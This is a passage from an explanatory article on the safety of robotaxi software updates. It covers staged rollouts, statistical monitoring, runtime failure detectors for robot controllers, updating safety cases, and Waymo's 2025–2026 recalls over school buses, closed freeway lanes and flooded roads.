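Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects this kind of reasoning. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk to safety engineers, he argues that treating a clean record as permission for more driving exposes other road users to undue risk. He extends the criticism to the phased release of updates and to arguments that start from a system being "probably perfect", as those based on a high value of P do. In the slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he writes that testing for safety without a driver in the car is unsafe, and that starting small will not fix that.

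Some arithmetic supports him. An update might cause one serious accident per million miles, with no other sign of trouble, and the company might need two days after the first accident to stop the cars. If all 1,000 cars have the update, they drive another 400,000 miles in that time and cause 0.4 more accidents on average, compared with 0.02 if only the 50 cars in the cohort have it. Staging prevents most of the later accidents but not the first one. The cohort may not even reveal the fault, since it drives 140,000 miles in two weeks and has only a 13% chance of an accident in that time. If it has none, the version would probably pass the gate.

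Staging is far more useful against a fault that causes frequent accidents. If the update causes one every 10,000 miles, the full fleet would have about 40 more in the two days after the first accident, compared with two in the cohort.

A staged rollout limits the damage from bad faults and is safer than giving the same version to every car at once, but it cannot make an untested version acceptable. The danger is that developers who plan to start small will release a version they would otherwise have held back. Bishop and colleagues do not defend such a release either, because their P has to come from evidence gathered before the cars go on the road. The disagreement is partly about whether anyone can justify a number like 80%, and Koopman's scepticism about that seems fair.

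Koopman's alternative is to base expansion on the safety case, the written argument and evidence that a system is safe, instead of on miles driven without an accident. His later article, *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, asks why companies are adding cars that still make basic mistakes, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. He suggests that safety drivers or remote monitors could prevent such behaviour. Developers can also reduce the risk to the public by basing their gates on more frequent and less harmful events, such as near misses and broken traffic rules, but they then have to show that those events predict accidents.

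### What a small cohort cannot show

Even a perfect statistical test applies only to the conditions in which the cohort drove. A version that passes every gate between June and August has not been tested on ice. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer driving to predict winter, and point out that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where the future fleet will operate. A larger summer cohort would still provide no data on winter driving. The developers can treat the first snowfall as another stage and let only a few cars drive in it, even if the whole fleet has had the version for months.

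Differences between locations can cause a similar problem, as when an Azure update failed in one French region. Comparing the new version with the old one in three cities without trams gives little evidence of how the new version will behave in a fourth that has them. A cohort should also include every type of hardware in the fleet. Li and colleagues found that compatibility problems were among the most common faults in Azure, often because the test environment had newer hardware or software than the machines that later received the update.

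Some faults depend on how many cars run the new version. Suppose the new version always waits for the other car at a narrow gap, so two cars running it wait for each other forever. If 5% of the fleet runs the new version, only 0.25% of meetings between two of the company's cars are between two cars running it. If two of the company's cars meet at a narrow gap 100 times a day, the fault will appear about once every four days during the first stage and 100 times a day after the full release.

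Shared services can fail in the same way. Suppose each car with the new version asks a remote assistant for help once an hour during a power cut, and each request takes three minutes. Fifty cars keep two or three assistants busy, but 1,000 cars need 50. If the company has 20, requests pile up and cars block the streets, although each car behaves as it did in the cohort. Simulation is probably better than a small cohort for finding this kind of fault, because developers can simulate the full fleet before it exists.

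### Rules for updates and wider permits

Regulators often separate permission to drive in more places from permission to change the software. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the operating domain of a driverless service. Waymo reported in a filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission that the DMV approved an amended domain on 21 November 2025. The DMV had also approved the company's new vehicle platform. These approvals control where the fleet drives and in which vehicles, but seem less suited to catching a regression in a routine software update.

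UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires carmakers in countries that apply it to have a certified process for managing software updates. A carmaker must record which versions its vehicles run and check whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to them. When an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This requirement does not protect against regressions in updates that install correctly.

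Since 2022, China has required carmakers to register over-the-air vehicle updates with the industry ministry before releasing them. Carmakers also need the ministry's approval if an update affects automated driving at level 3 or above, where the system does the driving under certain conditions. The ministry and the market regulator tightened their supervision in February 2025.

The US rules for medical devices come closest to a gate that a regulator has agreed in advance. Under a law from December 2022, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new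 application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, it could use images from a new scanner to retrain a program that reads X-rays, provided that the program's accuracy stays above an agreed level.

A robotaxi company could write a similar plan for its updates, with agreed tests, cohort sizes and stopping rules. Describing the changes in advance would be harder because retraining has side effects.

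## Monitoring a controller in use and undoing a release

A staged release cannot cover every condition, so developers keep monitoring a version after the whole fleet has it. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that monitoring can be used on much larger systems than advance proofs can, but gives weaker guarantees.

### Inputs, actions and outcomes

Suppose a robotaxi comes across a mattress lying in the road.

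An input monitor compares the sensor data with the training data and raises an alarm if they look too different. It can do this as soon as an unfamiliar object, such as a mattress in the road, comes into view, before the car has reacted. One common method, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and developers train the second to reproduce the first one's output on the training data. The second network's error is larger on unfamiliar data, so the error measures how unfamiliar a scene is. An input monitor misses mistakes in familiar scenes. It also detects regressions poorly, because a street looks much the same whichever version of the controller is driving.

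An action monitor checks the controller's output or internal signals for signs of trouble. Many controllers plan a short sequence of movements, carry out part of it and plan again. The STAC method compares the overlapping parts of successive plans, so it would raise an alarm if the car planned to pass the mattress on the left and a moment later on the right. The alarm can come before any harm, but the method misses a controller that is consistently wrong, such as one that drives steadily towards the mattress.

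An outcome monitor counts events such as hard braking, complaints and traffic citations. Hard braking can show up in the logs within seconds, while a complaint may take a day and a citation weeks. The monitor can catch a regression even if the inputs and internal signals look normal. But it raises an alarm only after the event, and it misses bad behaviour that nobody records, such as driving past a stopped school bus with no witnesses.

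### Detecting a change with CUSUM

Daily counts vary, so developers need a rule that separates a lasting change from ordinary variation. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses until they are unlikely to be chance. Let xₜ be the number of events on day t. The sum S starts at zero and is updated each day:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

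The alarm goes off when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. Developers usually set k halfway between the normal daily average and the higher average they want to detect, so S tends to fall on normal days and rise after a change. Because S never drops below zero, a long run of good days cannot hide a later problem.

Suppose 500 cars together brake hard 100 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the developers want to notice a rise to 110. They set k to 105 and h to 40. The cars receive a new version at the start of day 5.

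| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 97 | 108 | 101 | 94 | 112 | 109 | 118 | 103 | 114 | 107 | 116 |
| Events − 105 | −8 | 3 | −4 | −11 | 7 | 4 | 13 | −2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| S | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 11 | 24 | 22 | 31 | 33 | 44 |

The alarm goes off on day 11, the seventh day with the new version. No single day was unusual, since even 118 events is less than two standard deviations above normal. The sum was last at zero on day 4, which suggests the change began on day 5, when the cars received the update.

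A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, the averages are roughly these:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a rise to 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 118 days | 6 days |
| 40 | 336 days | 8 days |
| 50 | 930 days | 10 days |

Each step up in the table makes false alarms almost three times rarer and adds only two days of delay. By comparison, a rule that raises an alarm on any single day with more than 130 events would give a false alarm about every two years but take 44 days on average to detect the rise.

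CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough, unlike the sequential tests used at gates, which limit the chance of ever raising one. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. A week of ice would increase hard braking even if the controller had not changed, so developers should adjust k for each day's weather and mileage.

### Predicting failure during a run

CUSUM works over days, but a monitor meant to stop a robot before it fails may have only seconds. *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) formalizes the problem with a monitor that calculates a score at each moment and raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold. As with CUSUM, a lower threshold gives earlier alarms and more false ones.

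Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) tested an early monitor of this kind, SMARLA, on controllers trained by trial and error. Like the Atari players, these controllers score every available action. SMARLA groups situations with similar scores and records which groups have occurred so far in the run. A model trained on safe and unsafe runs then estimates the probability of a safety violation. The tests covered 1,000 runs of each of three simulated tasks.

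| Task | Violation | Violations caught | False alarms | Average steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Cart leaves its track | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | Car crosses the left border | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 |
| Driving on a three-lane highway | Collision | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 |

On the pole-balancing task, a stricter alarm rule removed all 11 false alarms but delayed the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. The highway results are the most relevant to real vehicles but also the weakest, because the monitor missed a third of the collisions and about half of its alarms were false. Training required more than 200 unsafe runs per task, which a robotaxi company could hardly collect on public roads.

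In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained monitors only on successful runs. Their method, FAIL-Detect, measures how far each moment of a run departs from those successes. It sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs should exceed it. They scored the method by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. A monitor that always raises an alarm scores 50%. Using the best version for each task, average balanced accuracy was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill.

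A monitor for a general-purpose robot also has to work on tasks that were not in its training data. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to recognise failure from a robot model's internal signals, using both successful and failed runs. They scored it on a scale where 100 means every failed run looks worse than every successful one, and 50 is chance. On new tasks, the better version averaged 78 in simulation, but no method they tested scored above 64 on a real robot. The team used familiar tasks to set thresholds meant to limit false alarms, but in three of five test setups the new tasks produced more false alarms than the limit allowed. A software update could cause the same problem, because retraining can change the internal signals the monitor relies on. Developers would then have to recalibrate the monitor for each version.

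*ReAP* (2026) compares several kinds of monitor on the same runs. Its own monitor checks the camera images for signs of failure and predicts the consequences of the next planned actions. The table shows results for one robot model, π0, on ten simulated household tasks.

| Method | What it checks | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty about the next action | 53% | 16% |
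| STAC | Consistency of successive plans | 58% | 24% |
| Random network distillation | Unfamiliar data | 87% | 41% |
| SAFE | Internal signals | 87% | 38% |
| ReAP | Images and predicted consequences | 87% | 40% |

The earliest alarms were of little use because their balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than chance. ReAP had a clearer advantage with another robot model, OpenVLA, where it reached 77% and raised alarms an average of a third of the way through the run. The FIPER monitor was slightly more accurate, at 81%, but its alarms came an average of four-fifths of the way through.

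High balanced accuracy can also be misleading. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives the usual definition, which counts an alarm at any moment of a failed run as a detection. Many experiments stop a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let failed runs continue to a time limit. If successes end by step 16 and failures continue to step 48, a timer that raises an alarm at step 24 will classify every run correctly without any sensor.

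Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, ran such a clock on the same tests as FIPER. The clock's balanced accuracy matched or exceeded FIPER's on four of five tasks, including PushT, where it scored 97% against FIPER's 71%. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, changing only the rule for when a run ended raised the clock's score from 50% to 96.5%. The clock had no significant advantage on a measure that rewards early alarms. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established that these monitors give useful early warning, which seems right for the methods they examined.

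In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that splits a robot model's internal activity into named features, such as "gripper about to close" and "gripper near the bowl". If the first is active and the second is not, the robot is probably about to close its gripper on nothing. In simulation with the model π0.5, the monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. The median alarm came ten steps after the failure began, so the monitor was detecting failures quickly rather than predicting them. Across the simulated tests, a time limit that raised an alarm once a run had lasted longer than 95% of successful runs was much slower, at 49 to 158 steps.

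On a real robot that had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, the best version of the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm. The median alarm came two seconds before the human operator stopped the arm. In a cup-stacking task, it caught every failure with the second cup and none with the first. These are small numbers, and the team could not rule out that the main version's results on the robot were due to chance.

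### Why unusual scenes and failures are different things

An unusual input does not always lead to a failure. Xu and colleagues gave their towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it that had not appeared in training. The robot usually failed but sometimes succeeded. With thresholds set on ordinary scenes, some monitors raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues say that many of these successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. But Gu and colleagues object to treating every unfamiliar situation as a failure, because general-purpose robots meet new tasks all the time.

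Controllers also fail in familiar scenes. Some choose their actions partly at random, so an unlucky choice can cause a failure in a scene that the training data covered well. Ahmed and colleagues point out that small errors can also add up over a long task. A car may also drive past a stopped school bus in bright daylight, even though the scene looks ordinary.

An input monitor can perform poorly even when unusual scenes are much more dangerous than ordinary ones. Suppose 200 of 10,000 trips include an unusual scene, and the controller fails on 5% of those trips and 0.1% of the rest, a 50-fold difference. A monitor that flags exactly those 200 trips catches ten failures, misses about ten others and raises 190 false alarms.

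### Updating a safety argument

A safety case relies on estimates made before release, such as how often a safeguard works. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to revise these estimates with data from operation. In the paper's invented example, an aircraft taxis along a runway by itself, using a network that estimates its position from camera images. A safeguard switches the network off when necessary. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 tests before release, so its estimated reliability is 75%.

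To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. Over the next ten taxi operations, the safeguard fails four times by its original definition. The updated estimate is

(24 + 6) / (32 + 10) = 71.4%

The four failures also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than expected, so the estimated frequency rises from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes increase the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. The official risk category is still "low". If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability rises to about 15 times its original value and exceeds the approved limit, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Safety engineers call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift.

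The safeguard worked in only six of the ten later operations. Ten operations are weak evidence, since a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would have about a 22% chance of failing at least four times in ten. But the formula may hide much of a real decline, because it gives the most weight to 32 tests from before the operators loosened the safeguard. Miles driven with the old version cause the same problem after a software update.

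Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, make their updates react more strongly to bad news. They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After r good observations and s bad ones, these are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Their example is a network that detects traffic cones. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. In a simulator, the monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a frame as bad if the network misses at least half of the nearby cones. Three bad frames in ten give a belief of 0.58, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Adding these ten results to the test record would lower the success rate only to 95.6%, so a large test record can hide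 a serious new problem. Their rule therefore adds a penalty that immediately moves some of the belief in the original claim to disbelief. If no more bad frames follow, belief recovers slowly.

This makes sense for an early warning, but the resulting number is no longer an ordinary probability of failure. The method also assumes that successive groups of frames are independent, although consecutive frames often show the same cones. The simulator provides the position of every cone, but a real car would need another source of information to count the cones it has missed.

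Herd and Heinemann suggest that a drop in confidence could lead operators to exclude certain scenarios, add human oversight or retrain the network. To prevent constant switching, operators could wait until the drop has lasted a minimum number of observations. Waiting is reasonable for a gradual decline, but too slow for a fault that could kill someone.

### Restricting the operating domain

The quickest response to a dangerous fault is often to keep the fleet away from the conditions that trigger it. A dispatcher can stop sending cars to a street, or suspend service in heavy rain, before anyone knows the cause. A rollback takes longer because every car has to install the old software, usually while parked.

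A restriction can also be safer than a rollback. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day, 1,000 of them in heavy rain. The new version fails on one in 1,000 trips in heavy rain, or about once a day. The old version did not have this fault, but a different one, which the update fixed, made it fail on one in 5,000 trips in any weather. Rolling back would therefore increase the failures from one a day to two. Keeping the new version and suspending service in heavy rain would avoid both faults, but the fleet would lose a tenth of its trips.

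Restricting use works only if the operators can recognise the dangerous condition in time. They can exclude a street or a type of weather, but they can't keep cars away from every cyclist at dusk. A car already on the road when heavy rain starts also needs a safe way to end its trip. Restrictions can also have side effects. If the operators ban cars from motorways, the cars will take city streets and meet more pedestrians.

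### When the old version is safe to return to

A rollback helps if the update caused the problem and the old version is still safe in current conditions. If the cause is a change in conditions, such as the first snowfall, the old version may do just as badly. Automatic rollback can also miss a mild regression, as it did in the experiment by Qin and colleagues.

The old version may no longer suit the rest of the machine. The delivery robot, for example, originally left a true gap of 30 centimetres by stopping at a faulty reading of 25. Suppose the developers retrained the robot to stop at a reading of 30 after the supplier corrected the sensor. If they later find another fault and restore only the original software, the robot will stop at a true gap of 25 centimetres. The combination of old software and corrected sensor has never passed a test. Developers can prepare by testing the old version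 with the current hardware, maps and connected services before they release the new one.

### A hurried fix is a new version

If neither version is safe, the developers need a fix and will be under pressure to release it quickly. But the fix is a new version too, and retraining the network to handle heavy rain may also change its behaviour on dry roads. A simple rule outside the network, such as a lower speed limit in rain, has more predictable effects, although it may lead other drivers to overtake more often.

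Showing that the fix works also takes time. By the rule of three, the developers need about 3,000 failure-free trips in heavy rain to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below one in 1,000. Even the whole fleet would need three days of heavy rain to complete them, and a small cohort would need far longer. Those trips would provide no evidence about dry roads. Simulation can supply some of the missing evidence sooner if it reproduces the original fault. The fix should therefore go through the same comparisons and staged release as any other version, while a restriction or a safe rollback protects the public in the meantime.

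## What the robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 show

Waymo has had to repair its fleet in a hurry several times, and its recalls are a public record of how these checks perform on real roads. A carmaker that finds a safety defect has to report a recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, and the cars often stay in service. Waymo's filings give causes and dates but don't describe the tests each version passed, so statements below about which step could have caught a fault are inferences.

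### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus has finished loading. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software already had a feature that makes a car move on if it is blocking a priority vehicle, such as a city bus or a school bus. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the car as blocking the school bus it had stopped for, or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on. This was a regression, because the behaviour appeared only with the new release. As with the delivery robot's corrected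 distance sensor, the feature worked as before, but the information it relied on had changed.

Comparing the old and new versions in simulation could probably have caught this. Both versions would stop for the bus, but only the new one would leave early. The scenario would have to continue until the bus retracted its stop arm, because a test that ended once the car had stopped would miss the early departure. The scoring would also have to count passing the bus as a failure.

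Log replay might also have worked, because as long as the old version waits, the recording shows what the new version would see until the moment the new version would pull away. Shadow running has the same advantage, but in the weeks before a release on 20 August it would have encountered few school buses, because most American schools are closed for much of the summer.

A small cohort was less likely than the whole fleet to reveal the fault. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told the US Senate that the fleet handles thousands of school-bus encounters a week, CBS News reported. If there were 3,000 a week and the new version failed in one of every 500, a cohort with 5% of the fleet would have 150 encounters a week and a 26% chance of at least one failure in that week. The whole fleet would have about six failures a week. The actual dates fit this pattern. Waymo had broadly deployed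 the release by mid-September, and the first known event came on 22 September.

### From the first event to the last repaired car

The filing has enough dates to calculate how long each step took.

| Step | Date | Days since previous step | Days since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the new version | 20 August 2025 | | 0 |
| First known event | 22 September | 33 | 33 |
| Decision to deploy an urgent fix | 30 October | 38 | 71 |
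| First cars receive the fix | 5 November | 6 | 77 |
| Last cars receive the fix | 17 November | 12 | 89 |
| Decision to conduct a recall | 2 December | 15 | 104 |
| Recall report submitted | 10 December | 8 | 112 |

The fleet therefore drove with the fault for 56 days after the first known event, and 38 of those days passed before Waymo decided to deploy the fix. Waymo's monitoring picked up that event, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then went on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. But the company connected it with the new release only after engineers investigated a rise in such events in October. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the reason.

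Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. A rollback in early October would presumably have prevented most of them, since the earlier version did not behave this way, but it might also have brought back faults that the August release had fixed. Waymo does not mention a rollback in its filing.

The fix was fairly quick once Waymo had decided on it, but the formal recall came later. On 24 November an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned to file a recall (Topka, 2025), and Waymo's Safety Board decided to do so eight days later.

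### Why cars went on passing school buses

Waymo's vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the fix. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. The violations did not all have the same cause.

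Some violations happened before every car had the update. Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place, but this was premature, because the 12-day rollout had only begun that day. By 20 November the district had recorded five more violations. Cars still running the old software may explain some or all of them. The last citation on Waymo's own list is consistent with this, since it dates from 14 November, during the rollout.

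Other cars passed buses after the whole fleet had the update. On 1 December a car drove past a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a school district letter quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. The district then lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Even if each car had met a bus every five minutes and made no mistakes, the 96 encounters would have ruled out only failure rates above about 3%. The district's transport director says two or three more violations followed.

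Nobody has established publicly what caused these later events. The update may have removed only part of the conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way. The cars may also have had trouble recognising the bus's signals. Peña told the Senate that Waymo was working with the district to collect data on different lighting patterns, which suggests that recognition was at least part of the problem. If so, the December events involved a different fault, and fully repairing the August regression would not have prevented them.

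The violation on 12 January 2026 involved a human mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes it in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming towards a school bus was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

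A simulation of the software alone could not have caught this, because the software stopped correctly and sent the assistant a sensible query. Waymo could have tested the car and the assistants together by adding recorded scenes with known answers to the assistants' work and counting their mistakes. Even a low error rate matters in a large fleet. If cars send this query 100 times a week and assistants get it wrong 1% of the time, one car a week will receive permission to pass a school bus. A stricter rule, such as requiring a second opinion whenever the car detects possible active signals, would lower that number but make waits longer.

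NHTSA returned to the problem in November 2026 after finding that most of the incidents it knew of happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It is examining whether the remedy was adequate and has not reached a conclusion. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), but the summer holidays make up a good part of that period.

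Waymo also maintains that the November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. This could be true, but a fair comparison needs the number of stopped buses that each group met, because Waymo accounts for a small share of Austin's traffic as well as a tiny share of the little over 7,000 illegal passes the city's cameras record each year. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for this number for every Waymo car, along with Waymo's tests and simulations and a description of what remote assistants do.

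### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. Its cars started driving into construction zones the following April. The table combines the dates in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with dates from the later recall, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
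|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car enters a closed construction zone in Phoenix | |
| 19 April | Five more such events in Phoenix | A safety committee starts meeting on 20 April and restricts freeway driving until new precautions are in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again on 19 May and decides on a recall on 8 June |
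| 16 to 29 June | | All 3,871 affected vehicles receive new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | |
| 9 November | Three more | California bars Waymo from its freeways on 11 November |

The first precautions seem to have been too specific to the April events. In Phoenix, cars had driven past signs that closed a ramp, into zones that the road authority had planned in advance. In the Bay Area, they drove between the cones that separated a closed lane from an open one. A better list of planned closures helps with the Phoenix problem but does little to stop a car from weaving through cones to avoid something else.

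Waymo attributed the May events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The June update improved recognition of construction zones, changed the software's priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ability to help a car that had entered one.

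The events on 9 November took place on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. According to Rivers, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles on Interstate 280 a day later and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The police were holding traffic back with a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* that patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, for example while someone removes debris ahead.

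California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the Burlingame incursion had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Before its driverless cars can return to freeways, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The regulator set this requirement after the cars had been deployed. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

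Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else too. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall, for 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on the remedy when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

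The 24 events in the table happened on at most 12 separate days. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. This makes a fault more visible but also more dangerous, since seven cars can enter the same lane in one night. It also means live monitoring could help. If an alarm from the first car had closed that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet within minutes, some of the other cars would have stayed out.

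Searching simulations that combined a closed lane with a second hazard, such as a lorry stopped in the open lane, was probably the best chance of finding the fault before release. A car that handles each hazard alone may still choose badly when it meets both. The school-bus fault was of the same type, because waiting for a bus and making way for one are both sensible but can conflict. A controller with 30 such aims has 435 pairs to test, which a simulator can do easily. Making the construction zones realistic is harder, since work crews arrange cones, signs and vehicles in many different ways.

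### Regressions and gaps in ability

The August 2025 release made cars worse at something they had done correctly. In the freeway problem, by contrast, the cars seem never to have been reliable enough around closed lanes, and this became visible when many of them began carrying passengers on freeways. The June recall covers software going back to March 2022, and Waymo doesn't connect the fault with any particular release. The November incidents are harder to classify, because the June update could have left part of the problem unfixed, or a later update could have made it worse.

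The recall over flooded roads is a clearer example of a gap. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. As Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted driving that day in places and weather with a high risk of flooding, but had no final remedy when it filed the recall in May. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles and again went back to March 2022.

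Comparing the old and new versions would not have revealed the flood problem, because both would have driven into the water. Developers could have found it by simulating a flood on a fast road and checking whether the car stopped. They could also have found it by reviewing the operating domain, if someone had asked what the car should do in each kind of weather its cities get. Because the car did detect the water, even a test that gave the planner information about the flood directly, without camera images, might have been enough.

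The difference also affects the response. A rollback can't restore an ability that no earlier version had, so the quick options for a gap are to restrict the fleet or add a safeguard outside the controller. Waymo could restrict driving on flood-prone roads within hours because it knew where they were and could follow the weather. School buses stop on ordinary streets all over a city, so the Austin district instead asked Waymo to stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, more than eight hours in total. Waymo refused, and the district's spokesperson said the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

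### Koopman's criticism of quick fixes

In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written after the June recall, Koopman argues that each time, Waymo made a quick fix, said it had handled the problem and kept driving, and then more incidents followed. He points out that each recall came only after prominent news stories, though he concedes that this doesn't prove the stories caused the recalls. He thinks a company that put safety first would have begun an urgent review after the single event on 11 April, without waiting for five more. He also thinks operational restrictions are hard to get right because nobody can track every hazard on the road in real time.

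The filings support him on school buses and construction zones. On floods, the filing of 6 May lists only one event, so it doesn't show whether the restrictions failed afterwards. His point about the delay also seems fair, because driving into a closed work zone is plainly an error, and no statistics are needed to recognise it. Keeping the Phoenix cars off freeways from 12 April would have meant fewer trips for Waymo but would probably have prevented the five events on 19 April.

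The autumn events strengthen the criticism but also change it, because haste can't be the whole explanation. The June repair was not especially quick. Waymo restricted freeway driving for 37 days, looked for the causes, rewrote parts of the software and filed a recall, and its cars still entered closed lanes again in October. Showing that a fix works is also very hard when the situation is rare and looks different each time. If the fleet passes 100 freeway work zones a day, a month without an incursion puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 1,000, which would still allow one incursion every ten days.

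Operators therefore need a low threshold for pausing a repaired fleet again. Waymo's cars had eight closed-lane incidents over five weeks before the three on 9 November, and Waymo paused its fleet nationwide only after California's ban. That delay is hard to defend after what had happened in April and May.

Koopman also asks whether the trouble is a side effect of a move to end-to-end machine learning. The school-bus filing suggests that the cause was instead a fault in how two parts of the system work together. In it, Waymo describes a change in the prediction of other road users that interfered with a separate feature for making way. A single network could have similar conflicts inside it, and they would presumably be harder to trace.

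### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo responds that it finds and fixes such problems and has far fewer crashes than human drivers. In a statement about the June recall, quoted in FOX 26 Houston's *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, the company stressed that it had voluntarily restricted freeway driving. It reports no collisions from the school-bus regression or from the 11 closed-lane events in October and November.

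Waymo's latest figure, cited by Rivers, is 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In February 2026, Peña's written testimony to the Senate, reported by Shepardson for Reuters, said Waymo's cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or worse as human drivers over the same mileage in the same conditions. These are the company's own calculations, but a difference this large would remain even if the human benchmark were off by a good deal. If the figures are even roughly right, replacing Waymo's cars with human drivers would lead to more serious injuries.

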